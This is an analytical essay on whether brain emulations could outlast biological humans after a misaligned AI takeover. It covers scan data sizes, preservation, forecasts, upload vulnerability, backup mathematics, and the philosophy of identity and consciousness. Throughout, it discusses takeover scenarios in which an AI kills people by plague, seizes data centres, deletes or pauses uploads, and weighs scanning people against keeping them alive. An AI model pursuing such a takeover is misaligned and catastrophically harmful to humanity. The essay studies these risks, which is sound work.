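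A later experiment included the kind of comparison the reviewers wanted. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) modelled a female fly's brain and nerve cord without training the network. Their virtual fly reached 95 percent of the odour sources in a set of obstacle courses. When they shuffled the connections but kept the number of connections each neuron had, it reached 18 percent. When they switched off the virtual fly's senses and replayed the leg commands from the original version, it reached 2 percent.

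This is much better evidence that wiring alone can produce some behaviour. But the body again converted simple commands into steps, and only seven of the 15 nerve pathways tested fully met the criteria. In one part of the brain, a smell activated 68 percent of the cells, compared with 5 to 10 percent in a real fly, until the researchers weakened one class of connection. The virtual fly could learn to avoid an odour, but neither project tested whether a model had kept anything the original fly had learned, and a human upload would need to keep a lifetime of such memories.

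### How much data one brain would take

The human sample has a volume of 1.05 cubic millimetres, and its images take up about 1.4 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). A whole brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so its raw images would take up about

1.4 ÷ 1.05 × 1,200,000 ≈ 1.6 million petabytes.

Zanichelli and colleagues give 2 to 2.8 million petabytes for images with a resolution of 10 nanometres in every direction.

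A record of the connections would be far smaller. The memo's author puts the number of synapses at 170 trillion. If the record lists them under the neuron that sends the signal, each entry only has to identify the neuron that receives it. Picking out one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, or about five bytes, and one more byte could give a rough strength. The total is

170 trillion × 6 bytes ≈ 1 petabyte.

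So the wiring of a whole brain could take less storage than the raw images of that one cubic millimetre. The brain wiring of all 8.2 billion people alive today would take about as much as the raw images of 5,000 whole brains.

Whoever deleted the images would have to be confident that they had kept everything important. Six bytes leave no room for the types of receptor at a synapse or the chemistry inside each cell. If those details affected memory or personality, nobody could recover them, because the scan would have destroyed the brain.

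### What preservation keeps

Someone who dies before emulation exists could have their brain preserved until it does. The best-studied method is aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which fixes the brain with chemicals and then stores it at low temperature. This stops all electrical activity, but in laboratory animals it has kept the connections between neurons intact, and researchers expect it to keep most proteins and other large molecules in place.

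Long-term memory may survive the loss of the brain's electrical activity. *Structural brain preservation* describes operations in which surgeons cool patients until this activity stops, and the patients later wake with their memories and personalities largely intact. In one experiment, worms that had learned a behaviour still showed it after scientists froze and revived them, though *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* notes that nobody has independently replicated the result. Because the patients and worms recovered in their own bodies, these cases show that memories can survive a pause, but not that anyone could read them from a dead brain.

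Neuroscientists are divided on whether memories could be recovered from a preserved brain. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists in *What are memories made of?* The median respondent gave a 41 percent chance that a perfectly preserved brain would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, but answers clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent. For a full emulation that reproduced the original's long-term memory, the median was 40 percent, or 62 percent if researchers had also recorded that brain's activity while it was alive.

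Only about 8 percent of the people who received the survey responded. The questions were also about ideally preserved brains, whereas a real donor's brain usually goes without blood for some time before preservation, which can destroy cells and synapses. The chances for a real preserved brain are therefore probably lower.

### Forecasts, and whether AI would get there first

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked when somebody would first emulate each of three species. The median respondent expected the first worm emulation around 2045, the first mouse around 2065 and the first human around 2125, with a 10 percent chance of a human by 2075. Other forecasts are earlier. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) ran a model many times with different assumptions about progress. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives his median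 as 2064. Schons expects a human emulation "likely in the next few decades", and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate.

The field has missed ambitious targets before. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain, and the European Union launched the related Human Brain Project in 2013 with about €1 billion. Several of Blue Brain's original goals proved harder than expected, according to the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025. In November 2026 Stanford announced that it plans to build a "digital twin" of the human brain from five years of new data, and The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether this is feasible or useful.

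None of these forecasts implies that ordinary research is likely to produce human uploads by 2030. The memo predicts that AI will be able to do all human intellectual work within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, which would very likely be before the first upload. Spending more on emulation now would hardly change that order, because the memo estimates that an extra $100 million would bring uploads forward by only about nine days. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that emulation research could even speed up AI, because researchers could learn useful tricks from the brain before they can copy a whole one. The memo estimates that this effect would be small, perhaps a day for the same $100 million.

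An advanced AI could then finish the work much faster than humans would. It could trace the wiring with little effort, but it would still have to wait for physical steps. Lab-grown neurons take one to three months to mature before anyone can use them to study learning. The AI would probably test the whole process on a mouse, and preparing a human brain for imaging takes several weeks. The memo estimates that all this would take at least six months, and more likely over a year. *AI 2027* has uploading available by 2029, more than a year after its AIs become far better than human researchers, so its date is plausible if AI improves as quickly as the story supposes.

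Scanning everyone who dies in its plague would be much harder. By the memo's estimate, scanning one human brain would take 16,000 microscopes a full year, even with better equipment than anyone has now. Sixteen billion microscopes, about two for each person alive today, could scan a million brains a year and would need about 8,200 years to scan everyone. An AI might build faster microscopes, but preserving the brains first and scanning them later would be far easier. Eight billion brains would fit in a cube about 215 metres across. But the robots would have to reach billions of bodies before the brains deteriorated.

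## Whether uploads would outlast biological humans

Whether uploads would outlast biological humans depends on how the humans died and on whether the uploads were running, in storage or not yet made. A plague can't infect a computer, so existing uploads would survive one that killed every biological human. But they would still need electricity, working chips and an owner who left the machine on.

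| Cause of death | Uploads running on human-owned computers | Stored scans and preserved brains | People the AI scans as or after they die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plague | Immune, but lose power unless machines replace the dead staff | Survive at first, though frozen brains need fresh coolant | Possible if robots reach the bodies in time |
| Nuclear war | Very exposed if they share a few data centres | Survive in remote or underground stores | Fire and decay destroy many brains first |
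| Industrial expansion | Can tolerate the heat, but the AI has other uses for their chips and power | Need little, but may lie in the way | Possible if the AI will accept a short delay |
| Deliberate purge | Easy to erase | Hidden copies may last, with nobody to run them | The AI has no wish to scan them |
| Cyberattack | An attacker could erase them all at once | Safe if offline | Does not arise unless the attack also kills bodies |

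### Uploads on human-owned computers

If a plague killed the people who run the power stations, uploads would soon run short of power. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives a middle estimate of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips per upload. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so one upload would need up to 14 megawatts before cooling, about 140,000 times as much as a human body. Once the grid failed, a data centre's backup generators would usually have fuel for only a day or two. The uploads would then need robots to run the power stations, and those robots would most likely belong to the AI that had released the plague.

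Buterin hopes to avoid this dependence by giving uploads robot bodies. In *My response to AI 2027* he suggests that this is perhaps the only measure that would stop an all-out biological war with an AI from being extremely dangerous. But no humanoid robot could carry 20,000 chips. The memo mentions an estimate that doing the brain's work might take about a thousandth of the computing that a detailed emulation needs. Even then, an upload would draw around 14 kilowatts, which would quickly drain a humanoid's battery. Buterin is writing about a world where superintelligent AIs have already redesigned everything, so much better chips are a fair assumption. With anything like today's chips, though, the upload would have to run in a distant data centre and control the robot from there, so it would stop if the data centre did.

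Nuclear war would threaten uploads more than biological humans. RAND's researchers expected some humans to survive because people live in too many places for all of them to be hit, but uploads would probably live close together. The economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* imagines a future economy run by uploads, most of whom live in a few giant cities. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* objects that a few big bombs could kill the whole upload population. A reply under *Secure homes for digital people* explains that uploads would have a good reason to crowd together because they would want to talk to each other without long delays.

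A nuclear war could destroy every upload by hitting a small number of targets. All the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run roughly 2,000 uploads, which would draw about 28 gigawatts and could fit in 28 very large sites. The world has more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Any uploads that survived would have the advantage of not needing food in a nuclear winter. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes points out that an AI that started such a war to gain power would also need some computers to survive. The AI would protect its own computers, though.

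Uploads could tolerate the heat and loss of farmland that industrial expansion would bring, but they run on chips, the resource most useful to the AI. According to the memo, the chips for a single upload could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a current frontier model. An hour of an upload's thinking would also cost 40 to 200 times a senior professional's hourly rate. An indifferent AI would therefore gain from switching off an upload on the first day, while it might not need a particular village's land for years.

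If every computer in the world were hacked, a biological person could survive, at least for a while, but an upload might not. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded that the safety of brain emulation depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders win in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their computing time, but is more likely to destabilise world politics if thieves can easily take it. They tentatively expected that computers could be made secure.

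Buterin is more confident. He accepts that some bugs will always remain, either because human intentions are hard to write down or because nobody bothers to perfect unimportant software. He thinks neither reason applies to the machine that keeps someone alive, since its job is simple to state and its owner will pay to get it right. This is plausible if the defenders' AI is nearly as good as the attacker's and is on their side. It is less plausible if the uploads rely on chips or security software that the attacker made.

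Better security also can't protect an upload from the computer's owner. *Secure homes for digital people*, by Paul Christiano, describes how cryptography might let a digital person keep control of their own mind and surroundings even when an enemy holds their code. The enemy couldn't read or alter the person, because the program would run only in its original, encrypted form. But Christiano accepts that the enemy could still make extra copies of the person, return them to an earlier state, or kill them. The full scheme would also slow the program down by a factor of roughly ten billion with current methods. Christiano wouldn't be surprised if better methods reduced this to a factor of two, but thinks 10,000 is also quite plausible.

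In the discussion, someone asked why digital people wouldn't keep physical control of their own hardware, as we do with our bodies, and was told, "That's plan A." After a takeover, that plan would have failed almost by definition, because an AI with effectively all power would control the data centres. It could delete every upload in them without the searches of islands and bunkers needed to find the last few thousand biological humans.

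### What backups can do

John Smart, a futurist who co-founded the Brain Preservation Foundation, thinks that once people can emulate minds and store many copies, both on Earth and elsewhere, even catastrophes that destroy humanity become a negligible risk. He was replying to the argument that preserving a person's brain only lowers their chance of an untimely death from nearly 100 percent to the chance of such a catastrophe.

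The mathematics supports him if the copies fail independently. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, start with a chance *µ* that any one copy is lost in a given period. The chance of losing all *N* copies in that period is

*µ*ᴺ.

If each copy has a 10 percent chance of destruction in a century, the chance of losing all five copies in the same century is 1 in 100,000. Even if somebody quickly replaces lost copies, a fixed number of copies will eventually all be lost together. But Sandberg and Armstrong prove that, with replacement, a collection has some chance of lasting forever if it grows with the logarithm of time, which is very slow growth. At the same 10 percent risk, about nine copies would be enough after a million centuries.

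The result changes completely if one event can destroy every copy. Let *c* be the chance of such an event. The chance of losing everything is then

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *µ*ᴺ.

If the shared risk *c* is 5 percent, a person with one copy has a 14.5 percent chance of being lost. Five copies reduce this to just over 5 percent, but even a thousand can't reduce it below 5 percent. Sandberg and Armstrong expect shared risks to dominate in practice, and note that a large collection of backups might attract terrorists.

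Smart's claim is therefore reasonable for an asteroid, a war between countries or a failed power grid, all of which would miss some of the copies. A hostile AI is different because it can look for them. Buterin wants each person's backup on Mars to run on a robot from another manufacturer, so that one design flaw can't affect both. This wouldn't help if the same AI, or two AIs that had made a deal, controlled both manufacturers and the spacecraft. Somebody also has to start a backup, so even a perfect copy on Mars could sit unused indefinitely if everyone who knew about it had died.

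### Whether an AI would fear uploads

An AI might have more reason to get rid of uploads than of biological humans. *3. Uploading*, an essay in a series on AI and ethics, argues that digital minds would have most of the advantages that make AI dangerous: they could run faster, copy themselves, exchange information more quickly and perhaps improve their own abilities. They would also have ordinary human motives, including ambition. Scientific American's article on *The Age of Em* predicts that fast, copyable uploads will become so powerful that they could take all the income biological humans live on. If so, uploads might outlast biological humans by driving them out, even without an AI takeover.

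Early uploads would be poor rivals for an advanced AI, though. The memo estimates that they could run at most about five times as fast as a person, because thousands of chips would all have to finish each tiny step before any could start the next. A thousand copies of one brilliant general would need 20 million H100-class chips, half the memo's estimate of the world total at the end of 2026. The same chips could run more than a million copies of an AI. Better chips or a simpler way to run uploads would make them more threatening, but AIs would benefit from better chips too.

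In the discussion of *3. Uploading*, a commenter suggested that society could power down any upload who made trouble, or copy that person less often. An AI in control could do the same to every upload. A paused upload can't plot, so an AI that feared uploads would have a good reason to stop running them but only a weak reason to delete them.

Before a takeover, the AI couldn't count on pausing the uploads. If some were helping a human government defend its networks, an AI planning an attack might try to destroy those uploads first.

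### Copies in storage

A stored scan is easier to hide than any person because it gives off no heat, grows no food and never needs to contact anyone. A scan on a shelf in a disused mine could survive a plague, a nuclear war, every cyberattack and probably a purge, until its storage medium decayed. Magnetic tape lasts for roughly 30 years, and some glass and metal media should last far longer. But hiding a scan works only if somebody friendly eventually finds it and can run it, and the AI is the most likely finder if it has killed everyone else.

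Preserved brains vary more in how long they would last without maintenance. Those in liquid nitrogen would thaw within months if nobody refilled the tanks. Nectome, an American company, preserves brains chemically with aldehydes. According to *Planning for preservation in the age of AI*, an essay that Nectome paid for, a brain preserved this way can be stored indefinitely at natural temperatures, such as those in Arctic permafrost. It could therefore outlast the power grid, the supply of coolant and Nectome itself. Industrial expansion could still damage it, because the waste heat that made the planet too hot for people would also melt the permafrost.

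### Scanning everyone else

Most people would have no upload or scan when an AI took over, so they would survive digitally only if the AI made one. According to the memo, even a superintelligence probably could not scan people and leave them alive, because the scan has to show details about 15 nanometres across. MRI shows details of about 100,000 nanometres. A light microscope shows details of around 1,000 nanometres, but only to a depth of about a millimetre. If so, an AI would have to scan people after they died, or kill them to do it.

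It would also need somewhere to keep the results. The memo allows about 100 bits for each synapse, roughly twice as much detail as the six-byte record worked out earlier, which comes to 2 petabytes a person. For everyone alive today, that is

8.2 billion × 2 petabytes ≈ 16,000 zettabytes,

where a zettabyte is a million petabytes. IDC's *Installed Base of Storage Capacity More Than Doubling by 2023* (2019) forecast that all the world's storage devices together would hold 11.7 zettabytes in 2023. The scans would need about 1,400 times as much. On hard drives of 30 terabytes each, one person's scan would fill 67 drives weighing about 47 kilograms, not much less than the person.

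A more detailed record of a brain's wiring, including the position and shape of every branch, would take far more storage. Nowinski, in *From the synaptome to the connectome*, calculated that it would need between 8.5 and about 1,570 petabytes per brain, depending on the detail kept and the number of synapses assumed. Recording the whole population would take between 6,000 and 1.1 million times IDC's figure. Storing everyone's raw images would be impossible for a long time, since the images of about a dozen people at most would have filled all the storage in IDC's forecast. The AI would have to extract the wiring from each brain's images and delete them as it went.

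Storing everyone's scans would be very hard for today's industry but easy for an AI whose industry keeps doubling. Growing 1,400-fold takes between ten and eleven doublings, and the Earth overheats after about 12 doublings of energy use. An AI that wanted the scans before then would have to make storage an early priority, or keep the brains in preservative until it had room for the data.

Even then, the stored uploads might never be run again. A commenter on the Redwood Research notes pointed out that the AI might leave them paused until it met aliens who cared about them, which might never happen. Greenblatt agreed that an upload who never runs again is dead, but he expects that an AI with any motive to run some of them would do so, because this would take very little of its eventual resources.

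### Whether an AI that kept scans would also keep bodies

Greenblatt thinks a misaligned AI that spared people at all could well leave them in their bodies, even though he guesses that uploads would take fewer resources. His estimates are up to a billionth of an AI's long-run resources for preserving the Earth and about a trillionth for uploads. These figures seem to support people who expect an AI to keep only scans, who often give the difference in resources as their reason.

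Almost none of the thousandfold gap comes from looking after people. If 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts of food energy and farms turn 1 percent of the light they receive into food energy, feeding everyone takes about one part in 5 trillion of the Sun's output. Greenblatt says in the discussion of his notes that even giving humanity a whole star after a few decades would take far less than 10⁻²⁰ of the resources an AI could reach. By Ord's figures for lost galaxies, a month's delay at the start would lose more than a billion times the resources of that star.

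The gap comes from delay, and from how much of the Earth the AI leaves intact while it grows:

| What the AI keeps | Delay to its expansion | Share of long-run resources lost |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads only | Under 2 days | 1 trillionth |
| Biological humans in shelters | 1 month | 17 trillionths |
| A habitable Earth | 1 year | 200 trillionths |
| A habitable Earth, if growth in space is slow to start | 3 years | 600 trillionths |

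The figures of a month and three years are near the top of Greenblatt's guesses. He imagines the AI growing at full speed until it can build shelters, pausing if necessary to move people into them, and then continuing to grow. Bodies in shelters would take about 17 times as much as uploads, and the rest of the gap comes from preserving oceans, forests and a bearable climate. Christiano's guess for the Earth is lower: in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he thinks keeping it livable would delay an AI by more like a month than a year.

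The estimate for uploads may be too low. To scan people, an AI has to find them and either bring them in or send machines to them, just as it would to put them in shelters. Greenblatt told a sceptical commenter that the two delays seemed comparable, so keeping people alive in their bodies might take hardly any longer than uploading them. Uploads would also take little power to run only on much better computers than ours. On today's chips, at 14 megawatts each, running all 8.2 billion people at normal speed would take about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ watts. That is nearly as much power as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, and using it on Earth would overheat the planet.

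Another commenter calculated how much computing an AI could do with the matter needed to keep people alive. If a comfortable human life requires 100 times a person's weight in matter, and the best possible computer does 10³⁵ operations a second per kilogram, then the matter supporting one person could do as much computing in one second as all of today's computers could in 3 billion years. The commenter concluded that biological humans would not survive a misaligned takeover. The number is so large because it assumes the best possible computer. At 8,000 kilograms each, everyone alive today would need about a hundred-billionth of the Earth's mass, and the AI could also use other planets. The calculation matters to an AI that judges each kilogram by its best possible use, but such an AI would probably refuse to delay using a whole planet for people's sake anyway.

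Others argue that saving people's brain scans and leaving them alive would both take so few resources that the difference can't matter. On this view, any preference strong enough to make an AI save the scans should also be strong enough to make it leave the people alive, especially if they say they want that. Greenblatt thinks that if an AI cared slightly about people, a natural form of that care would include not uploading those who regard uploading as death, unless there was no better option.

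A rough calculation supports this for a patient AI. Suppose the AI would give up somewhere between a trillionth of its resources and all of them to spare people, and the amount is equally likely to fall within each of the 12 factors of ten in that range. If keeping the Earth takes a thousand times the resources that keeping uploads does, the gap covers three of those factors. That difference alone would make the AI keep uploads but not the Earth in a quarter of cases. If keeping bodies takes 17 times the resources that keeping uploads does, the AI would keep uploads but not bodies in about a tenth of cases. The even spread is only an assumption, but the gap would have to be far wider than anyone in the debate claims to explain most cases.

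Delay matters more to an impatient AI. An AI that would lose 1.8 percent of what it wanted by pausing for a month would lose only about 0.1 percent by pausing for two days. If sparing people were worth 1 percent to it, it would pause for two days to scan them, but let their bodies die rather than pause for a month. An AI in a close race with another might do the same.

The better argument for expecting scans without bodies concerns what the AI, or whoever might pay it, would want. A commenter who debated Greenblatt at length thinks that leaving humans exactly as they are is a very specific wish, and that a slightly kind AI would more likely have a different one. It might decide that people would prefer being uploads after thinking about it for a month, and upload them without waiting for them to agree. Scans also give the AI more options. It could sell them to many kinds of buyers, including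 collectors who wanted an untouched copy, and it could later rebuild bodies and even a solar system for a customer who insisted. It would lose only buyers who wanted lives to continue without interruption.

Greenblatt replies that some buyers would object to the AI doing anything to people that those people consider as bad as death. A sympathetic outsider would probably want this more naturally than anything else, since it requires only listening to the people concerned. But scans are still the safer choice for an AI that hasn't met any buyers yet. People have a good chance of surviving in their biological bodies if the AI spares them because it cares about them, since their requests should then count for a lot, but scans are more likely if it spares them only to sell them.

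### Preparing in advance

Some people already arrange to have their brains preserved partly because of AI. *Planning for preservation in the age of AI* is by someone who works mainly for MIRI, expects AI to go badly without a change of course, and has persuaded friends and relatives to consider preservation. The essay acknowledges that preservation would do little good if extinction were certain, because the preserved would die with everyone else. Its argument for preservation is based on the other possible outcomes. If AI goes well, it may cure ageing a few years too late for people who are old or ill now. If AI stalls, the preserved will have to wait longer to be revived.

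The essay also suggests that an AI might keep preserved people as historical records, much as a rich person would keep a great-grandmother's notes instead of burning them for fuel. Preserved brains would also be easier to spare than living people. An AI that spared the living would mainly lose the time it took to gather and protect them, but the few hundred preserved brains have already been gathered, and moving them to a safer building would delay nothing. However, they are easy to overlook, and an AI that had scans of billions of younger, healthier brains might see no need for a few hundred damaged ones.

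The chance of revival by a misaligned AI is probably small. The median neuroscientist in last year's survey gave a 40 percent chance that an ideally preserved brain could become a full emulation. If an AI that had taken over had a 10 percent chance of keeping and reviving such a brain, the overall chance of revival would be 4 percent, and lower for a brain that had gone without blood for hours. That may still be worth having for someone who is about to die. Some people would rather stay dead than wake up under an AI's control, and Nectome says it will cremate clients if events pass a limit the client has set.

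Becoming an upload while still healthy would be much riskier, even if the technology arrived before a takeover, which is unlikely on current forecasts. Greenblatt guesses that where industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, the takeover itself would kill about 25 percent of people on average. Even if all those deaths came from disease, which wouldn't affect an upload, an upload would be safer than a body only if its chance of losing power, being hacked or being switched off during the takeover was below 25 percent. That seems optimistic for someone running on rented chips in a data centre that the AI would want to seize first. The odds would be better for an upload with its own power supply and hidden backups, or if the AI was willing to lose a trillionth of its resources but not 17 trillionths.

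The upload would also have to be accurate. According to the memo, small errors in the rules for learning could leave a person effectively drunk or insane. A detailed scan destroys the brain, so nobody could keep their original body in case the upload failed.

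## Whether survival as an upload counts as survival

A person might not survive as an upload, even a perfectly accurate one. Suppose the plague in *AI 2027* kills a woman named Maria, a robot scans her brain an hour later, and the AI runs the scan ten years after that. The upload remembers Maria's childhood, makes her jokes and says it is her. But Maria has survived only if the upload feels something and is the same person as the woman who died. Even her survival would not settle whether humanity has survived.

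### Whether the upload would be conscious

Something is conscious if it has experiences, such as pain or the look of a red sunset. In *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, Chalmers (2014) says that a person whose upload was not conscious would arguably not exist at all, or would have at best "a sort of zombified existence".

Philosophers disagree about whether a computer could be conscious. Some hold the biological view that only living things can be conscious. Functionalists think consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect each other, so silicon would work as well as neurons if engineers organised it correctly. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He says that how a brain is conscious is as unexplained as how a computer could be, and he knows of no difference in principle between them.

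His main argument imagines replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with chips that respond exactly as the neurons did. The patient behaves normally throughout, so there are three possibilities:

- Consciousness vanishes suddenly. Then a single tiny part made the difference between a rich mental life and none, which is hard to believe.
- Consciousness fades. At some point the patient might see only in black and white while sincerely describing a red sunset, and would be badly wrong about their own experience without seeming confused.
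- Consciousness stays. Chalmers finds this by far the most plausible.

At the end, the patient's mind runs entirely on chips. Maria's upload would have the same kind of organisation and differ mainly in its history, so if the patient is conscious, the upload should be too.

Chalmers thinks consciousness is one of the properties that depend only on organisation, so a simulation could have it. People often object that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. He agrees, but points out that a simulated computer really is a computer.

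A believer in the biological view can resist the argument at the second possibility. The chips would make the patient describe a red sunset whatever the patient felt, so the description isn't evidence that the patient's experience is intact. The argument then depends on how implausible it is that someone could be so wrong about their own mind. It also assumes perfect copies of neurons, but Maria's brain had started to deteriorate before the robot reached it. *Replication Ethics* (2017) points out that what a mind is made of might affect the type of consciousness it has. Maria's upload might therefore have experiences that are nothing like Maria's.

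If the biological view is right, a kind AI could do terrible harm by uploading everyone in the belief that they would be happier. The uploads would thank it but feel nothing. Chalmers notes that we have no "consciousness meter" to test whether uploads are conscious. He expects that once people have friends with partly artificial brains, few will doubt that these friends are conscious. But the friends would behave the same whether or not they were conscious, so people would come to believe this even if it were false. An AI that cared about people and understood this would have a good reason to leave them in their bodies.

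### Whether it would be the same person

A conscious upload of Maria could still be somebody else. Chalmers imagines a twin who is identical to him, molecule for molecule. The twin has the same kind of experiences, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead. Having the same organisation as Maria is therefore not enough to make the upload Maria.

Psychological theories hold that a person continues as long as their later mental life follows from the earlier one in the right way, through memories, plans and character. On this view, Maria would continue as her upload if the scan had captured these. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli describes a common intuition in support of such theories. If surgeons put your brain in another body and your mind went with it, many people would say that you had swapped bodies. This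 counts against the idea that you are your whole body, but it doesn't show that you would survive on a computer, because the brain itself moves in the example.

Animalism is the view that each of us is a human organism. On this view, the plague killed Maria, and the upload is a new being with her memories. Some animalists think an organism can continue to exist after it dies, so Maria would still exist, but only as a corpse.

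The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, whether or not the later person is strictly identical to the earlier one. Suppose surgeons separate the two halves of a brain and put them in different bodies, and both patients wake up with the original person's memories. They can't both be the original, because they are two different people. But it would be odd to say that the original has lost everything that matters in survival, since transplanting either half alone would have been enough for the original to survive. On Parfit's view, a person who is uploaded could keep everything that matters in survival even if the upload isn't strictly the same person.

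These views give different answers depending on how the upload comes about:

| View | Gradual replacement of the brain | Scan that destroys the brain | Copy made while the original lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological theory | The person survives | The person survives | Both have a claim to be the person |
| Animalism | The organism ends at some unclear point | The person dies | Only the original is the person |
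| Parfit | What matters continues | What matters continues | What matters continues in both |

The case in the last column is a strong argument against Maria's survival. Chalmers imagines that technicians scan a man called Dave without harming him and run the copy. The man they scanned goes home to his friends, and it seems natural to say that he is Dave and the copy isn't. If so, it is hard to see how destroying Dave's body could turn the copy into Dave.

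Some philosophers hold that a person continues as whichever later being is most closely related to them, so the copy is Dave only if the original has gone. But then Maria's survival would depend on what happened to somebody else. If the AI started two copies of her at the same moment, neither would be closer to her than the other, so she would not survive, although she would have survived if it had started only one. Chalmers thinks an optimist about uploading does better to follow Parfit and say that Dave survives as both the original and the copy.

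There is an equally strong argument for survival, based on gradual replacement. Suppose surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. No single operation seems to kill him, so he is presumably still Dave at the end. The surgeons could do the same in hours or minutes, and it is hard to say at what speed the replacement would become fatal. If no speed is fatal, Dave should also survive having his whole brain replaced at once, which is close to what the robot did to Maria.

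One answer is that a little of Dave is lost each month. If 99 percent of what remained survived each month, about 37 percent would be left after 100 months. Chalmers replies that our brains constantly replace their own matter, so by the same reasoning ordinary life might be slowly killing us too. He thinks a better answer is that the intermediate stages matter. If a shipyard replaces a ship's planks one by one, the result seems to be the same ship, but a replica built from scratch is a new ship.

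Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that gradual replacement and scan-and-copy are equivalent with respect to identity. If so, anyone who would accept gradual replacement should accept scan-and-copy too. But a pessimist could agree and conclude that both methods are fatal.

Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive a destructive scan, but he would hesitate to have one. Philosophers are split on the related question of a teletransporter, which destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which 38 percent leaned towards calling this survival and 31 percent towards calling it death. Those with a psychological view of identity leaned towards survival by 67 percent to 22, while those with a biological view leaned towards death by 70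 percent to 12. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) cites a later survey in which 40.1 percent chose death and 35.2 percent survival. The duplicate in these surveys has a living brain, so presumably fewer philosophers would count uploading as survival.

### Whether humanity would have survived

Writers on AI often warn that it could destroy "us" without explaining what we are. Sauchelli argues that they should explain this, because what threatens our existence depends on what we are. If only uploads remained, we would be extinct if we are organisms, but not if we are minds that could run on a computer. Someone who expects to live on as an upload therefore can't consistently define extinction as the death of the last biological human.

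Several well-known definitions of humanity or its extinction deliberately leave out biology. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life" because he sees no reason to think that belonging to our species is what makes people valuable. Toby Ord's definition of humanity, quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, includes any new kinds of moral agents (beings that can respond to moral reasons) we create. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, defines extinction as the premature end of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". All three definitions allow humanity to survive as uploads, though Greaves's requires the uploads to be conscious.

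Finneron-Burns disagrees in *‘Humanity’*. She defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, so by her definition humanity ends if uploads replace people, however well the uploads live. She argues that it can matter to us whether humans or machines write the symphonies, because we feel kinship with our own kind, even though it may make no difference to the universe. Sauchelli isn't persuaded, and thinks she needs to explain why kinship with human bodies should matter so much. Many people do seem to care about it, though, and would not feel that humanity had survived if every child they knew had become a program.

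Definitions that include uploads may also include the AI that killed everyone:

| Definition of humanity | A world with only thriving uploads | A world with only the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The species *Homo sapiens* | Extinct | Extinct |
| Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing | Extinct | Extinct |
| Earth-originating intelligent life | Survives | Survives |
| The same, but conscious | Survives if uploads are conscious | Survives if the AI is conscious |
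| Humans and any new moral agents they create | Survives | Survives only if the AI is a moral agent |

The third row looks absurd, since the AI could delete every scan and humanity would still not be extinct. Bostrom can still call that outcome an existential catastrophe, because he also uses the term for any permanent and drastic destruction of our potential for desirable development. Greaves accepts that an AI could replace us without catastrophe, as long as it had the intelligence and capacity for feeling that make humans matter. She allows that the same could be true of an AI without feelings if it created large numbers of other beings with good lives. She is judging from an impartial point of view, and Maria would have reason to judge differently.

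Sauchelli says the difficulty is finding a meaning of "us" that includes some of our descendants and excludes dangerous AIs. A definition that requires a biological body excludes uploads along with the AIs. If having the right kind of mind is enough, uploads are included, but a conscious superintelligence might also count as one of our "exceptionally gifted brethren", as he puts it. He doubts that digital minds can have our kind of consciousness. If they can't, neither the AIs nor the uploads would be part of "us".

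A better test may be whether a mind continues the life of a particular human. Maria's upload has her memories and plans. The AI learned from billions of people's writing, but nobody's life continues in it. This test would need an extra clause for children whom uploads created and raised. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, imagines a human upload that makes itself superintelligent and takes over the world for selfish purposes. The test would count even that upload as human, which seems right, because a man who murdered everyone else on Earth would still be human.

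Survival would not necessarily prevent an existential catastrophe. Greaves considers defining such a catastrophe more broadly, as an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, perhaps 50 or 90 percent. If an AI gave the uploads a trillionth of the resources it could reach and did nothing worthwhile with the rest, humanity would survive but lose nearly all of its potential.

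### Being kept without being saved

It seems that a scan gives Maria only a chance of coming back, and that she is dead if nobody ever runs it. A patient in a coma might seem similar, since they are still alive because they may wake up, but they have a living brain, whereas the scan is only information about a brain that no longer exists. If information were enough for survival, it would be hard to say why it had to come from a scan. Chalmers thinks a superintelligence might rebuild someone quite accurately from videos, writings, medical records and other people's memories. If it could do that for Einstein, his archives would already make him a survivor, which is hard to believe.

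An optimist about uploads might also count some plague victims whom the robots never reached as survivors, if the AI rebuilt them from records and the result was close enough to the original. But the AI would have to invent any memory that had left no trace.

An AI could also alter a scan before running it. If it removed Maria's memories and gave her a new personality, she wouldn't have survived, according to psychological theories. Sauchelli notes that, on such theories, anything that broke everyone's chain of memories at once could threaten our existence even if nobody's body was harmed. An animalist would say that biological humans who went through this were still alive.

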